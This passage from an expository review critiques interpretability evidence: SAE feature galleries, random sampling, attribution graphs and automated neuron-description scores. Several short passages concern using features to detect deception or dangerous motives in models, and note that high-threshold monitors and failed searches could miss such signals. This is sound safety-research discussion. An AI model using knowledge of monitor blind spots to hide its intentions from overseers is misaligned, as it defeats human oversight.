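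Text synthesis now works much better because a language model can learn to write the text. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction as input and produce text that activates it in the original model. The reward is the cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's activations on the text, so training needs no human labels.

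In one test, the researchers took directions from activations on held-out passages, after subtracting the average activation. A single generated text reached an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the best match from a search of 10 million tokens, and the generated texts were also fluent. In another test, the researchers built directions for 334 known concepts, and an AI judge read eight texts and picked the matching concept from ten. The judge was right 96% of the time with generated texts and 61% with texts from the corpus search. Corpus examples can evidently be a poor guide even when a direction has a clear meaning.

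The generated texts are less varied than corpus examples, and an automated system described SAE features less well from them than from corpus text. They are also still top-activating examples, because the training rewards only the strongest match and ignores everything else that might activate the direction. The generator also produces text for any direction, including one drawn at random.

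## Anthropic's showcase features and its random samples, 2023 to 2025

If a program can write coherent text for a random direction, coherent text is weak evidence that a direction matters to the model. Researchers at Anthropic faced an older version of this problem in 2023, when they began publishing SAE features from language models. In response, they thoroughly tested a few features they had picked and tested randomly drawn features much less thoroughly.

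### Tests for the Arabic-script feature

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues first present four hand-picked features of a one-layer language model as an existence proof, then argue that the typical feature is interpretable. The four features respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits).

The team set out to show that each feature has high specificity and sensitivity, that it affects the model's output in a sensible way, that it isn't just a neuron, and that a similar feature turns up in another model. All four contexts use a distinctive set of characters, so a program can score any string $s$. For Arabic script, the score is

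$$\log\frac{P(s\mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)},$$

which compares how likely the string is in Arabic script with how likely it is in the data as a whole. For a string made up entirely of Arabic characters, the ratio inside the logarithm is 1 divided by the share of Arabic script in the data. At a share of 0.13%, that is about 770. A single character from outside the script brings the ratio almost to zero, and the program treats ordinary punctuation as outside the script.

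Across 40 million tokens, the Arabic-script feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with this score. The correlation falls if a feature fires too often or too rarely, so it reflects both specificity and sensitivity. The DNA feature reached 0.8, the Hebrew feature 0.55 and the base64 feature 0.38.

Some of the shortfall comes from errors in the program. The researchers examined cases where the program and the DNA feature disagreed, and in all but two the feature did indicate DNA. For instance, the program had missed sequences containing a space. They mostly attribute the base64 result to the program as well, because it also accepts hexadecimal strings, which a different feature handles. That is plausible, but it means the correlation can't show how sensitive the base64 feature is.

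The SAE learns only from activations, not from how the model uses them. To test whether the model uses the feature, the researchers removed its contribution while the model processed Arabic text. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, at medium as well as high activations of the feature. The researchers also fixed the feature at its highest observed activation while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and the new text matched the feature's meaning. Shi and colleagues require this kind of evidence for the stronger claims on their scale, because a network may not use a feature that people can describe well.

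The team also checked that the SAE hadn't merely found an unusually good neuron. Across all the neurons' top 20 examples, only one example contained Arabic script. Top examples could easily miss a neuron that responds to Arabic at medium strength, so the team also searched for the neuron whose activations best matched the feature's over about 40 million examples. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small fraction of what activates it.

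Finally, the researchers trained a second model on the same data from a different random start. An SAE for that model had a feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the original feature. Because both models learned from the same text, the match might reflect the text more than the models. As a control, the researchers shuffled the original model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others.

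These tests leave little doubt about the Arabic-script feature. But they work only for features that a program can check, and Bricken and colleagues mention text about fantasy games as a context that would be hard to define this way. So the most rigorous evidence is about fairly simple features, while people who hope to use interpretability for safety are more interested in abstract ones, such as features for deception.

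### A blind score for random features

To learn about the typical feature, the team first excluded about 11% of the 4,096 features, because 168 never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, then blindly scored 412 activation intervals from a random set of the remaining features and from some neurons, 162 features and neurons in all.

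He interpreted each unit using examples from across the whole activation range and the output tokens that the unit makes more likely. He then scored the unit out of 14, with up to three points for his confidence in the interpretation, five for how well the most active tokens in the interval fitted it, three for how well the output tokens fitted it, and three for how specific it was. A unit that lost points on output tokens could regain one if the tokens that fitted stood clearly apart from those that didn't.

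The median neuron scored 0, which meant that Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12.

Bricken and colleagues say, "very subjectively", that features above 8 seemed quite interpretable. That threshold looks generous, because confidence, output tokens and specificity are together worth nine points, so an interval could pass even if its examples didn't fit the interpretation at all. The median of 12 is more convincing, because a score that high requires at least three of the five points for fit.

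The sample was small, and intervals from the same unit share an interpretation, so the evidence is closer to 162 independent cases than to 412. This hardly matters for the comparison with neurons, because the median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features. It matters more for the claim that features are interpretable in absolute terms, which depends on the judgment of one rater, an author of the paper.

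The equal-width intervals overrepresent strong firings, and the stronger intervals fitted the interpretations better. A median interval score of 12 therefore doesn't imply that the median firing fits its feature's description equally well.

Features also did better than neurons in an automated test. Claude received a description of a unit and had to distinguish the output tokens the unit promotes from random ones. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

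A replication by Neel Nanda, an outside researcher the team had invited to comment, shows how much results can depend on which features are counted. Nanda trained an SAE on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its features were interpretable. But more than half formed a cluster that fired extremely rarely, and judging by their encoder weights, almost all of these were the same feature, which he couldn't interpret. Leaving out the cluster could therefore change the typical feature of such an SAE from unclear to quite clear. Bricken and colleagues think the rare cluster in their own SAE is an artifact of training, which is a fair reason to exclude it as long as readers are told.

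Readers could also check the result. The team published pages for every feature, with an option to sort them at random, and displayed all the features active on each token of 25 texts. Showing all the active features helps guard against cherry-picking, because an author who picks a text can't also pick which features will activate on it.

The scores don't show how much of the model the features explain. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction lost 21% of the layer's benefit for predicting text. Even if every feature had scored 14, that 21% would have remained unexplained.

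### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was offering to customers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* opens with four features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The researchers chose them because they were straightforward to interpret, and say they are not representative of all the features.

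"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) set fewer goals for its showcase features than the 2023 paper had, dropping the requirement of sensitivity. It tried to establish that a feature's concept is reliably present when the feature fires and that changing the feature's activation has a relevant effect on the model.

They also needed a new way to measure specificity, since no list of characters can identify a discussion of neuroscience. They gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, the proposed interpretation of each feature and had it rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations on this scale:

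| Score | How the interpretation relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the text on which the feature fires |
| 2 | It is loosely related to that text, or related to the words nearby |
| 1 | It is related to the passage but not to the words near the firing, or only vaguely related |
| 0 | It is irrelevant to the whole passage |

Strong activations all received high scores. This is much better evidence than a page of 20 top examples, because the sample included weaker activations and the ratings could expose them. (The researchers also checked a number of examples by hand.)

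Weak activations were less specific, as in 2023, and Templeton and colleagues suggest five possible reasons. The model might use activation strength to represent its confidence that a concept is present. The feature might respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE might have failed to separate the features cleanly. Features whose directions overlap might interfere with one another inside Claude itself. The researchers' interpretation might also be slightly wrong in ways that show mostly at low activations.

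"Golden Gate Bridge feature" is still a good name if weak activations represent doubt or a loose connection, but not if the interpretation is wrong. The rubric can help a little in distinguishing the explanations, because a passage about another bridge should score 1 or 2, while interference should produce many zeros. Templeton and colleagues say that weak activations often keep some connection with the concept, which favors doubt or a loose connection as the explanation in those cases. The connection can be remote, however. For example, the transit feature fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

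Like Bricken and colleagues, they care more about the largest activations than about the weakest ones. They also observed that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse.

The best-known result came from steering. When the researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum observed activation, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With the transit feature at five times its maximum, the model's output mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. Anthropic then let the public chat with a steered model, Golden Gate Claude. Ten months later, Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, still called it "delightful".

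The demonstration is good evidence that this direction can push the model towards talking about the bridge. The researchers had based their interpretation only on text that activates the feature, so the interpretation could have failed this test. But they set the activation to ten times the maximum they had observed in ordinary text, whereas the 2023 experiment had stopped at the highest observed value. The result shows the direction of the feature's effect, but it shows little about how much the feature contributes when somebody simply mentions the bridge.

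It also can't show that other features would work as well. A later Anthropic note in *Circuits Updates* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) is about predicting which features will steer a model's behavior, which suggests that not all of them do.

Another feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* received less attention but was tested more thoroughly. It fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. The researchers wrote further examples to check whether it was a typo detector. The feature fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. It also fired on a division by zero, which involves no misspelling, so they concluded that it responds to a broad variety of errors in code.

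Steering supported this conclusion. With the feature set to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, it gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. In a further result, the model rewrote the code without the bug, but Templeton and colleagues admit that this depended on the details of the prompt. They also don't claim that the feature covers every kind of error, so its sensitivity to errors in general is unknown. But the English sentence and the division by zero ruled out a simpler reading, which many top examples might not have done.

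### Random features in Claude, and the missing measurements

For their later analysis of typical features, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on text it hadn't seen. On average, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons. They were also more specific when the researchers applied the rubric to random samples. When the researchers inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

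The precision of a random sample of 100 hardly depends on how many millions of features it is drawn from. If half of the sample met some standard, the margin of error on that share would be about ten percentage points. The more serious limitation is that the main conclusion only compares features with neurons. The median neuron had scored 0 in the 2023 test, so features could be much clearer than neurons while many of them remained obscure.

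On a sample of 10 million tokens, roughly 2% of the features in the smallest SAE never fired, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest SAE therefore had about 12 million live features out of 34 million. Any description of its typical feature depends on whether the other roughly 22 million are included.

Sensitivity remained largely unmeasured. Templeton and colleagues explain that it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and that a feature may represent something narrower than its examples suggest. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every case. That is impressive for an SAE trained mostly on other things, but an encyclopedia's definition of the bridge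 is about the easiest test one could set. It doesn't show how often the feature misses a passing mention. (Researchers have since measured sensitivity directly for large numbers of features.)

The team also could not say how many of Claude's concepts had their own feature. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. The researchers estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features. A gallery drawn from one of the team's SAEs will therefore overrepresent common concepts, even if nobody chooses features for being common.

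The features that attracted the most concern relate to deception, power-seeking, dangerous knowledge and the model's representation of itself. The researchers often found such features by writing prompts on a topic and looking for features that fired on them but not on contrasting prompts. In one search, they asked the model questions about itself, such as how it felt, and filtered out features that also fired on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts, for artificial intelligence that escapes human control, and for people who say they are fine without meaning it.

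This list is easy to overinterpret, because the weather question controls for little besides the format of a conversation. Many of the features might fire on any personal question, or on any text about robots, and the search couldn't distinguish these from features specific to Claude's view of itself. Templeton and colleagues urge caution, pointing out that a model might use a feature for harmful AI simply to explain that the model itself is harmless. They also state that their work doesn't show that any of the features are useful for safety.

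### Casper's critique

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published *EIS XIII* (2024) on the day *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out. He praised the paper's experiments but complained that, like much prominent interpretability work, it relied on illustrative examples and "cherry-picked proofs of concept". He thought Anthropic had not shown that SAEs could compete with other methods on practical tasks such as finding and removing a harmful behavior. He was beginning to suspect that the research served Anthropic's public image more than safety.

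Casper had published ten predictions about the paper two weeks earlier. He judged that it had fulfilled three of them and scored it at −0.74. A prediction he had made with probability $p$ added $1-p$ to the score if the paper fulfilled it and subtracted $p$ if it did not. The total is therefore the number of fulfilled predictions minus the number he had expected, which was 3.74. By this measure, the paper "underperformed" by less than one prediction out of ten. The score treats all ten as equally important, though, and his main complaint was about practical tasks and comparisons with other methods.

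The charge of cherry-picking is the weaker part of the critique. Templeton and colleagues disclosed how they had chosen the opening features, drew only a modest conclusion from them, and compared random features with random neurons. Casper also objected that the paper doesn't discuss *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, although its own methods seem prone to the same illusion. That is a gap in its account of earlier work. But the researchers looked well below the top-activating examples, and they found that features learned from text alone also responded to relevant images. A pattern specific to one text dataset would be unlikely to extend to images, although the researchers showed this response only for selected features.

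His demand for baselines is harder to answer. When a commenter asked whether steering didn't count as a practical task, Casper replied that the team had steered with whatever features it happened to find. A fairer test would choose the desired changes in advance, try to make them with SAE features, and compare the results with those of established methods such as fine-tuning. The comparison in the paper's appendix doesn't meet this standard because the team chose its seven cases from those where feature steering worked.

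The best defense is that it was reasonable for Anthropic to run the scaling experiment first. In 2024, nobody knew whether SAEs would find clear features in a large commercial model. As another commenter observed, independent researchers could run some of the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment. This justifies publishing without the baselines, but it doesn't replace them or support any claim that SAEs were already useful for safety.

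Another commenter looked for problems in the paper's own data on a feature for AI that threatens humanity. Among the feature's weakest activations, the commenter found text that was clearly about this threat, and admitted to cherry-picking the example. One example can't show how often this happens, but it refutes the idea that weak activation always means weak relevance. It also suggests that a monitor with a high activation threshold would miss some relevant text.

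Casper and some commenters also disagreed about who was responsible for exaggeration. The venture capital firm a16z had told the British parliament that recent advances had resolved the problem of understanding AI models. Casper thought Anthropic's publicity had encouraged such claims, while the commenters blamed a16z, since Anthropic's researchers had often said the problem remained unsolved. Casper singled out the sentence "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models," which seems ambiguous. It is true if some features are interpretable, but many readers will take it to mean that most are. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats the sentence as one of the most basic claims of Anthropic's program, and notes that the company's assessment elsewhere is more measured.

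### A parody of feature pages

Seven weeks before *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an April Fools' post had jokingly made a similar complaint. It presented a handful of absurd SAE features, supposedly selected at random. One feature's activations spelled out "let me out of the box" in Morse code. Another fired on events that *The Simpsons* had predicted, and also on a fictional first contact with aliens in 2025, which the show had not predicted. Three more responded, respectively, to criticism of effective altruism, criticism of that criticism, and criticism of the criticism of the criticism.

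Much of the humor comes from how the supposed researchers interpret features. When a feature makes no sense, they adjust the display until it does, while assuring the reader that they are taking care not to fool themselves. For instance, they look at more and more context around a DNA sequence and decide that the feature detects a Japanese variety of brown rat.

Bricken and colleagues mention features that at first made no sense to them but became understandable on deeper inspection. An unfamiliar pattern may well take time to recognize, so this is reasonable in itself. It becomes a problem when the same examples suggest the interpretation and are the only evidence for it.

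The best reply to the parody is that researchers can test an interpretation on examples they didn't use to form it. Someone who believed in the Japanese-rat feature could collect new DNA sequences from rats and other animals and predict which would activate it. Predictions on unseen text, blind scoring and a truly random sample would each have exposed the invented features, and Anthropic's 2023 paper had already used all three. The parody is therefore a stronger criticism of the habit of reading meaning into feature pages than of that paper. The parody wasn't hostile to the field either, and ended by recommending a tutorial to anyone who wanted to do real SAE research.

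### Attribution graphs and the prompts that worked

By 2025, Anthropic's researchers were tracing how features interact, so they also had to select prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. They trained a relative of the SAE to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million features. Then, for a single prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the output. They removed the minor connections with an automatic rule and grouped related features by hand.

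In one case, Anthropic's researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first activates features for Texas and then combines them with features for capitals to reach Austin. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features instead, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as success cases and "a biased sample", and present them as existence proofs. They say that even in the successful cases, the findings capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

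A figure like this is rare and very useful to readers, but it covers only prompts the researchers chose to try, presumably with some idea of what might work. The share could be quite different on prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. "Satisfying" is also the researchers' own judgment, and they say the share is hard to quantify precisely.

Anthropic's researchers guarded against choosing cases by how well the experiments turned out. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, and tried to run these experiments only after settling on the case studies. So although they picked prompts with clear graphs, the experiments still tested the graphs' predictions about the model. If the Dallas graph had been wrong, the swap to California would probably have shown it.

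In the case study on poetry, features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, and changing them altered how the line ended. The team found such features in about half of the poems it investigated. Without that figure, a reader might have concluded from the rabbit couplet that the model plans every line. The researchers leave open whether the model doesn't always plan its rhymes or the method sometimes misses the plan.

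The failures matter most for anyone who wants to use the method to check that a model is safe. A graph that exposes a hidden motive is informative even if most graphs are hard to interpret, but a search that finds nothing is much less informative when the method often fails to explain what the model is doing. Lindsey and colleagues accept that finding no problem would be only modest evidence against a model being dangerous.

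*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes how its examples were chosen even more fully. The researchers made graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia snippets, after filtering out those with uninteresting next words. GPT-5.4 rated the graphs for interestingness, and the researchers reviewed the best 10 by hand and displayed the two they found interesting. In one, the text described a highway that follows "the North", and features for rivers were active in the model Gemma-2-2B before any mention of water. The model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", and the researchers suggest that it had been planning ahead.

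The two displayed graphs are 0.2% of the total, but that isn't a success rate either, because nobody reviewed the other 990 by hand. Among 1,000 graphs, a few will probably look like planning by luck, even if the model never plans. The river graph is therefore rather weak evidence without an intervention like the one on Texas, though it is a good candidate for one.

### Disclosure in Anthropic's 2026 reports

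Anthropic's reports from 2026 include several kinds of disclosure, only some of which concern how the researchers selected examples. Goel and colleagues published their work on steering in a monthly collection with a warning to treat the results as a colleague's preliminary experiments, not as a mature paper. The next collection, which contains a post by Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, carries the same warning. Readers can learn from it how finished the work is, but they still need to know how the researchers chose their examples, since both preliminary and polished results can come from either a random sample or a hand-picked set.

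Der and colleagues worked on SAEs that describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of single tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tests them on a 12-paragraph set of instructions that Claude wrote and the paper calls "contrived." Claude also wrote eight questions, each designed to depend on a particular paragraph. For example, one question asks for 347 multiplied by 28, and the matching paragraph tells the model to solve mathematical problems step by step. The researchers measured the matching paragraph's share of the influence on each answer. In every case, the share was higher than it was for a neutral question, with all three types of SAE they tried.

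This is a clean test because the researchers knew in advance which paragraph ought to matter and had eight chances to be wrong. But the design is artificial, since real instructions overlap and real questions often depend on several at once. The test therefore shows only that the method can find the right paragraph when there is one clear answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, relates Claude's internal representations to a theory of consciousness from neuroscience. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the report and presents their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers. They say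 that the report was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions, and they marked the passages of their commentary that deal with later findings.

Outsiders questioned the work before publication and readers can see their comments, which partly answers Casper's complaint that Anthropic avoids peer review. However, Anthropic chose the commentators, and Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop the theory that inspired much of the report. They are well placed to judge whether the comparison with the brain is sound, but no outsider can judge whether the published examples are typical of the model without access to the examples the researchers left out.

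## Descriptions written from top examples and how they are scored

Publishing a page for every unit, as OpenAI did for CLIP, lets outsiders look for unclear units, but nobody can read millions of pages. In automated interpretability, a language model reads examples that activate a unit and writes a short description of it. The same model or another one then uses the description to predict the unit's activations, and the description is scored on how well the predictions match the real activations. Because every unit can have a description and a score, researchers don't have to choose which units to show, but they still have to choose the inputs for writing the descriptions and for scoring them.

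### Explain, simulate, score

The best-known version comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. GPT-4 first reads text on which a neuron's activation is highest, along with the activation at each token, and writes a description. A second copy of GPT-4 then receives only the description and some text, and guesses the neuron's activation at each token. This step is called simulation. If $a_i$ is the true activation at token $i$ and $s_i$ the simulated one, the score is their correlation,

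$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(s_i-\mu_s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the guesses are no help.

According to *Automated Interpretability*, class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the team would have preferred a more demanding test than correlation: replacing the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 was running, and measuring how much its predictions changed. That took too much computation to do routinely, and correlation proved to be a reasonable substitute. The team also checked that people preferred higher-scoring descriptions.

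GPT-4 wrote better descriptions from top examples than from random text. Choosing text for scoring was harder, because most neurons fire so rarely that a small random sample may contain no firings, and a polysemantic neuron may have no short description that fits everything it does. The researchers therefore also reported *top-and-random* scores, which use a mixture of top-activating and random text.

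On random text, the scores were generally quite low, and they fell further in later layers. Top-and-random scores were more encouraging, but even these averaged only 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. OpenAI's announcement reports that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were "not very interesting". By the count in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the description captured more than half the variance in activation for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. (Half the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, since the share is the correlation squared.)

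These figures cover every neuron, so they are much better evidence about the typical neuron than any gallery. But the share of neurons with high scores isn't the share that a person could understand, because a low score can also mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern or simulated it badly. GPT-4 was worse than people at both tasks.

The team also searched for directions that were easier to describe than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction to fit the simulation better, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the average score rose to 0.718. Because the procedure adjusts the direction to raise the same score used to measure its success, this result is less impressive than it looks.

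A high score is also weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI says only that, according to GPT-4, a description scoring 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". The invented unit described earlier fires on 10,000 of 10 million tokens, with the strongest 3,000 firings about bridges and the other 7,000 about a mixture of things. GPT-4 would see only bridges in the top examples and would describe the unit accordingly. If the scoring sample has five more top excerpts and five random ones of 64 tokens each, and the firings are spread evenly, there is about an 80% chance that the 320 random tokens include none of the 7,000 other firings. In that case, nothing in the sample would contradict a description that fits only 30% of the unit's firings.

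### Testing the best descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same kind of sample can also fail to reveal that a description is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description says "2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of finding one among five random excerpts is about 0.5%.

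To see how often such mistakes occur, Huang and colleagues randomly selected 300 of the about 1,700 neurons (roughly 0.6% of the total) whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on all text that fits the description and on nothing else. To test whether the neuron fires on all fitting text, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. To test whether it fires on nothing else, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

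On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the text that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the text they fired on fitted the descriptions. The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of what many readers would expect. A neuron described as responding to four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003", and it also fired on a sentence about revamping a website.

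The descriptions contain information about the neurons they describe. Their F1 score, which combines sensitivity and specificity and is high only when both are high, averaged 0.56. It was 0.00 when the researchers paired the same descriptions with randomly chosen neurons.

OpenAI could reasonably object that this test is stricter than its claim. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI had claimed only to describe the strongest activations. That may explain much of the low specificity, since weak activations often have other causes. It can't explain the low sensitivity, because zero is the most lenient threshold and the neurons were still inactive on more than a third of the text that fit their descriptions.

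Across the 300 descriptions, GPT-4's scores also had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy, so a reader couldn't use them to pick out the most reliable descriptions. A strong correlation was unlikely because all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

For each description, the researchers also trained a linear classifier to recognize the concept from the activations of the 16 neurons with the most similar descriptions. The F1 score rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons from a layer already gave 0.69. So choosing neurons by their descriptions hardly helps when a classifier can use several of them. Donnelly and Roegiest similarly found that random sets of neurons predicted sentiment well.

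Finally, Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 uses the neurons as the descriptions suggest. For a neuron said to respond to years, they ran a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" but replaced the neuron's activation with the one it has for a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions. The test could miss a neuron that contributes a little alongside many others, since changing one neuron might not be enough to change the answer.

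### Examples from the top or from the whole range

If top examples produce misleading descriptions, an obvious remedy is to show the describing model weaker examples too. Paulo and colleagues tried this with SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They gave 40 short text excerpts per feature to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, taken either from the top of the activation range or from all of it.

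They scored the descriptions mainly in two ways. In *detection*, a model reads the description and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a piece of text. In *fuzzing*, the model is given text with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. Each test used 100 texts on which the feature fired, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it didn't. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The paper's appendix discusses two features for which the choice of examples made a large difference, in opposite directions.

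| Examples shown | What the description says | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First feature:* top | Buffers that separate or protect things | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| *First feature:* whole range | Buffers, zones or cushions, and also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| *Second feature:* top | Food, often leftovers, and eating, serving or storing it | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| *Second feature:* whole range | Words near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.54 | 0.57 |

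The first feature activated most strongly on text about buffers, so a model given only those examples had no evidence that the feature also responds to Buffy the vampire slayer. For the second feature, the weaker examples seem to have obscured a clear pattern about food, and the model wrote a description vague enough to fit almost any English sentence.

These are selected cases, and the difference is much smaller for the typical feature. Over more than 500 features, the median detection score was 0.72 for descriptions written from top examples and 0.74 for those written from examples across the whole range of activations. For fuzzing, the medians were 0.73 and 0.76 or 0.77, depending on how the researchers sampled the range. Descriptions from top examples scored slightly better on a third measure, which takes less compute and compares the embedding of a description with those of the texts.

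Descriptions from top examples were better at ruling out text on which the feature doesn't fire, but their accuracy fell faster as the feature's activation got weaker. This trade-off isn't visible in the averages. A test that used only top examples would have missed the drop in accuracy, since it would check the descriptions only where they work best.

How high a description scores also depends on the question that the scoring model has to answer. One feature's description, about web addresses containing search terms or other parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation. Recognizing a marked web address is easy, but simulation requires saying exactly which parts of the address activate the feature. Other features score poorly because the description concerns the wrong thing. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words to do with reputation, although the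 text that activates it has no simple description. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless. (A high score needs a control as well, since automated scores may not distinguish trained networks from random ones, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports.)

Even a detection score of 0.93 is hard to interpret when the test uses equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts. A description could reach that score by accepting 91% of the texts on which a feature fires and wrongly accepting 5% of the others. If the feature fires in one text in a thousand, about 51 texts in every thousand would fit the description, and the feature's sensitivity, the share of those texts on which it fires, would be under 2%. Paulo and colleagues recognize part of this problem. Many features fire on under 0.1% of the data, so random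 non-firing texts seldom contain the relevant word and can't show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in certain contexts. They suggest using texts that activate similar features as a harder test.

### The pets neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues give a general account of these problems in the 2025 paper that introduced the neuron for dogs and cats. They point out that almost every way of scoring a description compares two lists. One list, $A$, has a 1 for every input on which the unit fires and a 0 for the rest. The other, $C$, has a 1 for every input that fits the description. If $|A|$ and $|C|$ are the numbers of 1s in each list, and $A\cdot C$ is the number of inputs with a 1 in both, then

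$$\text{specificity} = \frac{A\cdot C}{|A|}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{A\cdot C}{|C|},$$

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{A\cdot C}{|A|+|C|-A\cdot C}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,A\cdot C}{|A|+|C|}.$$

Bau and colleagues used IoU to measure overlap in network dissection. F1 equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.

Oikarinen and colleagues use "recall" for what is called specificity here and "precision" for sensitivity, because they, like Huang and colleagues, treat the unit's activation as the truth and the description as a prediction of it. Most people would instead treat the unit as a detector that can be right or wrong about the concept, which swaps "recall" and "precision".

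In the example, the dataset has six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three, so $A = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$.

| Description | Specificity | Sensitivity | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The top examples include only the first three images, so checking descriptions against them measures only specificity, and "pet" and "animal" both get perfect scores. Adding more top examples wouldn't distinguish the two descriptions, because any other picture of a dog or cat would also fit both.

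Sensitivity has the opposite weakness. The descriptions "dog" and "cat" each get a perfect score because the neuron fires on every dog and every cat, and sensitivity doesn't measure what else activates it. Only "pet" gets a perfect score on IoU and F1.

Many studies with human raters have measured only specificity. In network dissection, for example, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels they judged in the last layer, but many of those labels could still be too broad.

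### Two checks on eighteen metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two checks that any scoring metric ought to pass. Both start with the correct labels for a concept that describes a unit well. In the *missing labels* check, they delete each positive label with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the *extra labels* check, they add wrong positive labels at random until there are about twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. If $s$ is the metric, $C$ the correct list and $C'$ the damaged one, the average change in score is

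$$\Delta s = \mathbb{E}\big[s(A, C') - s(A, C)\big].$$

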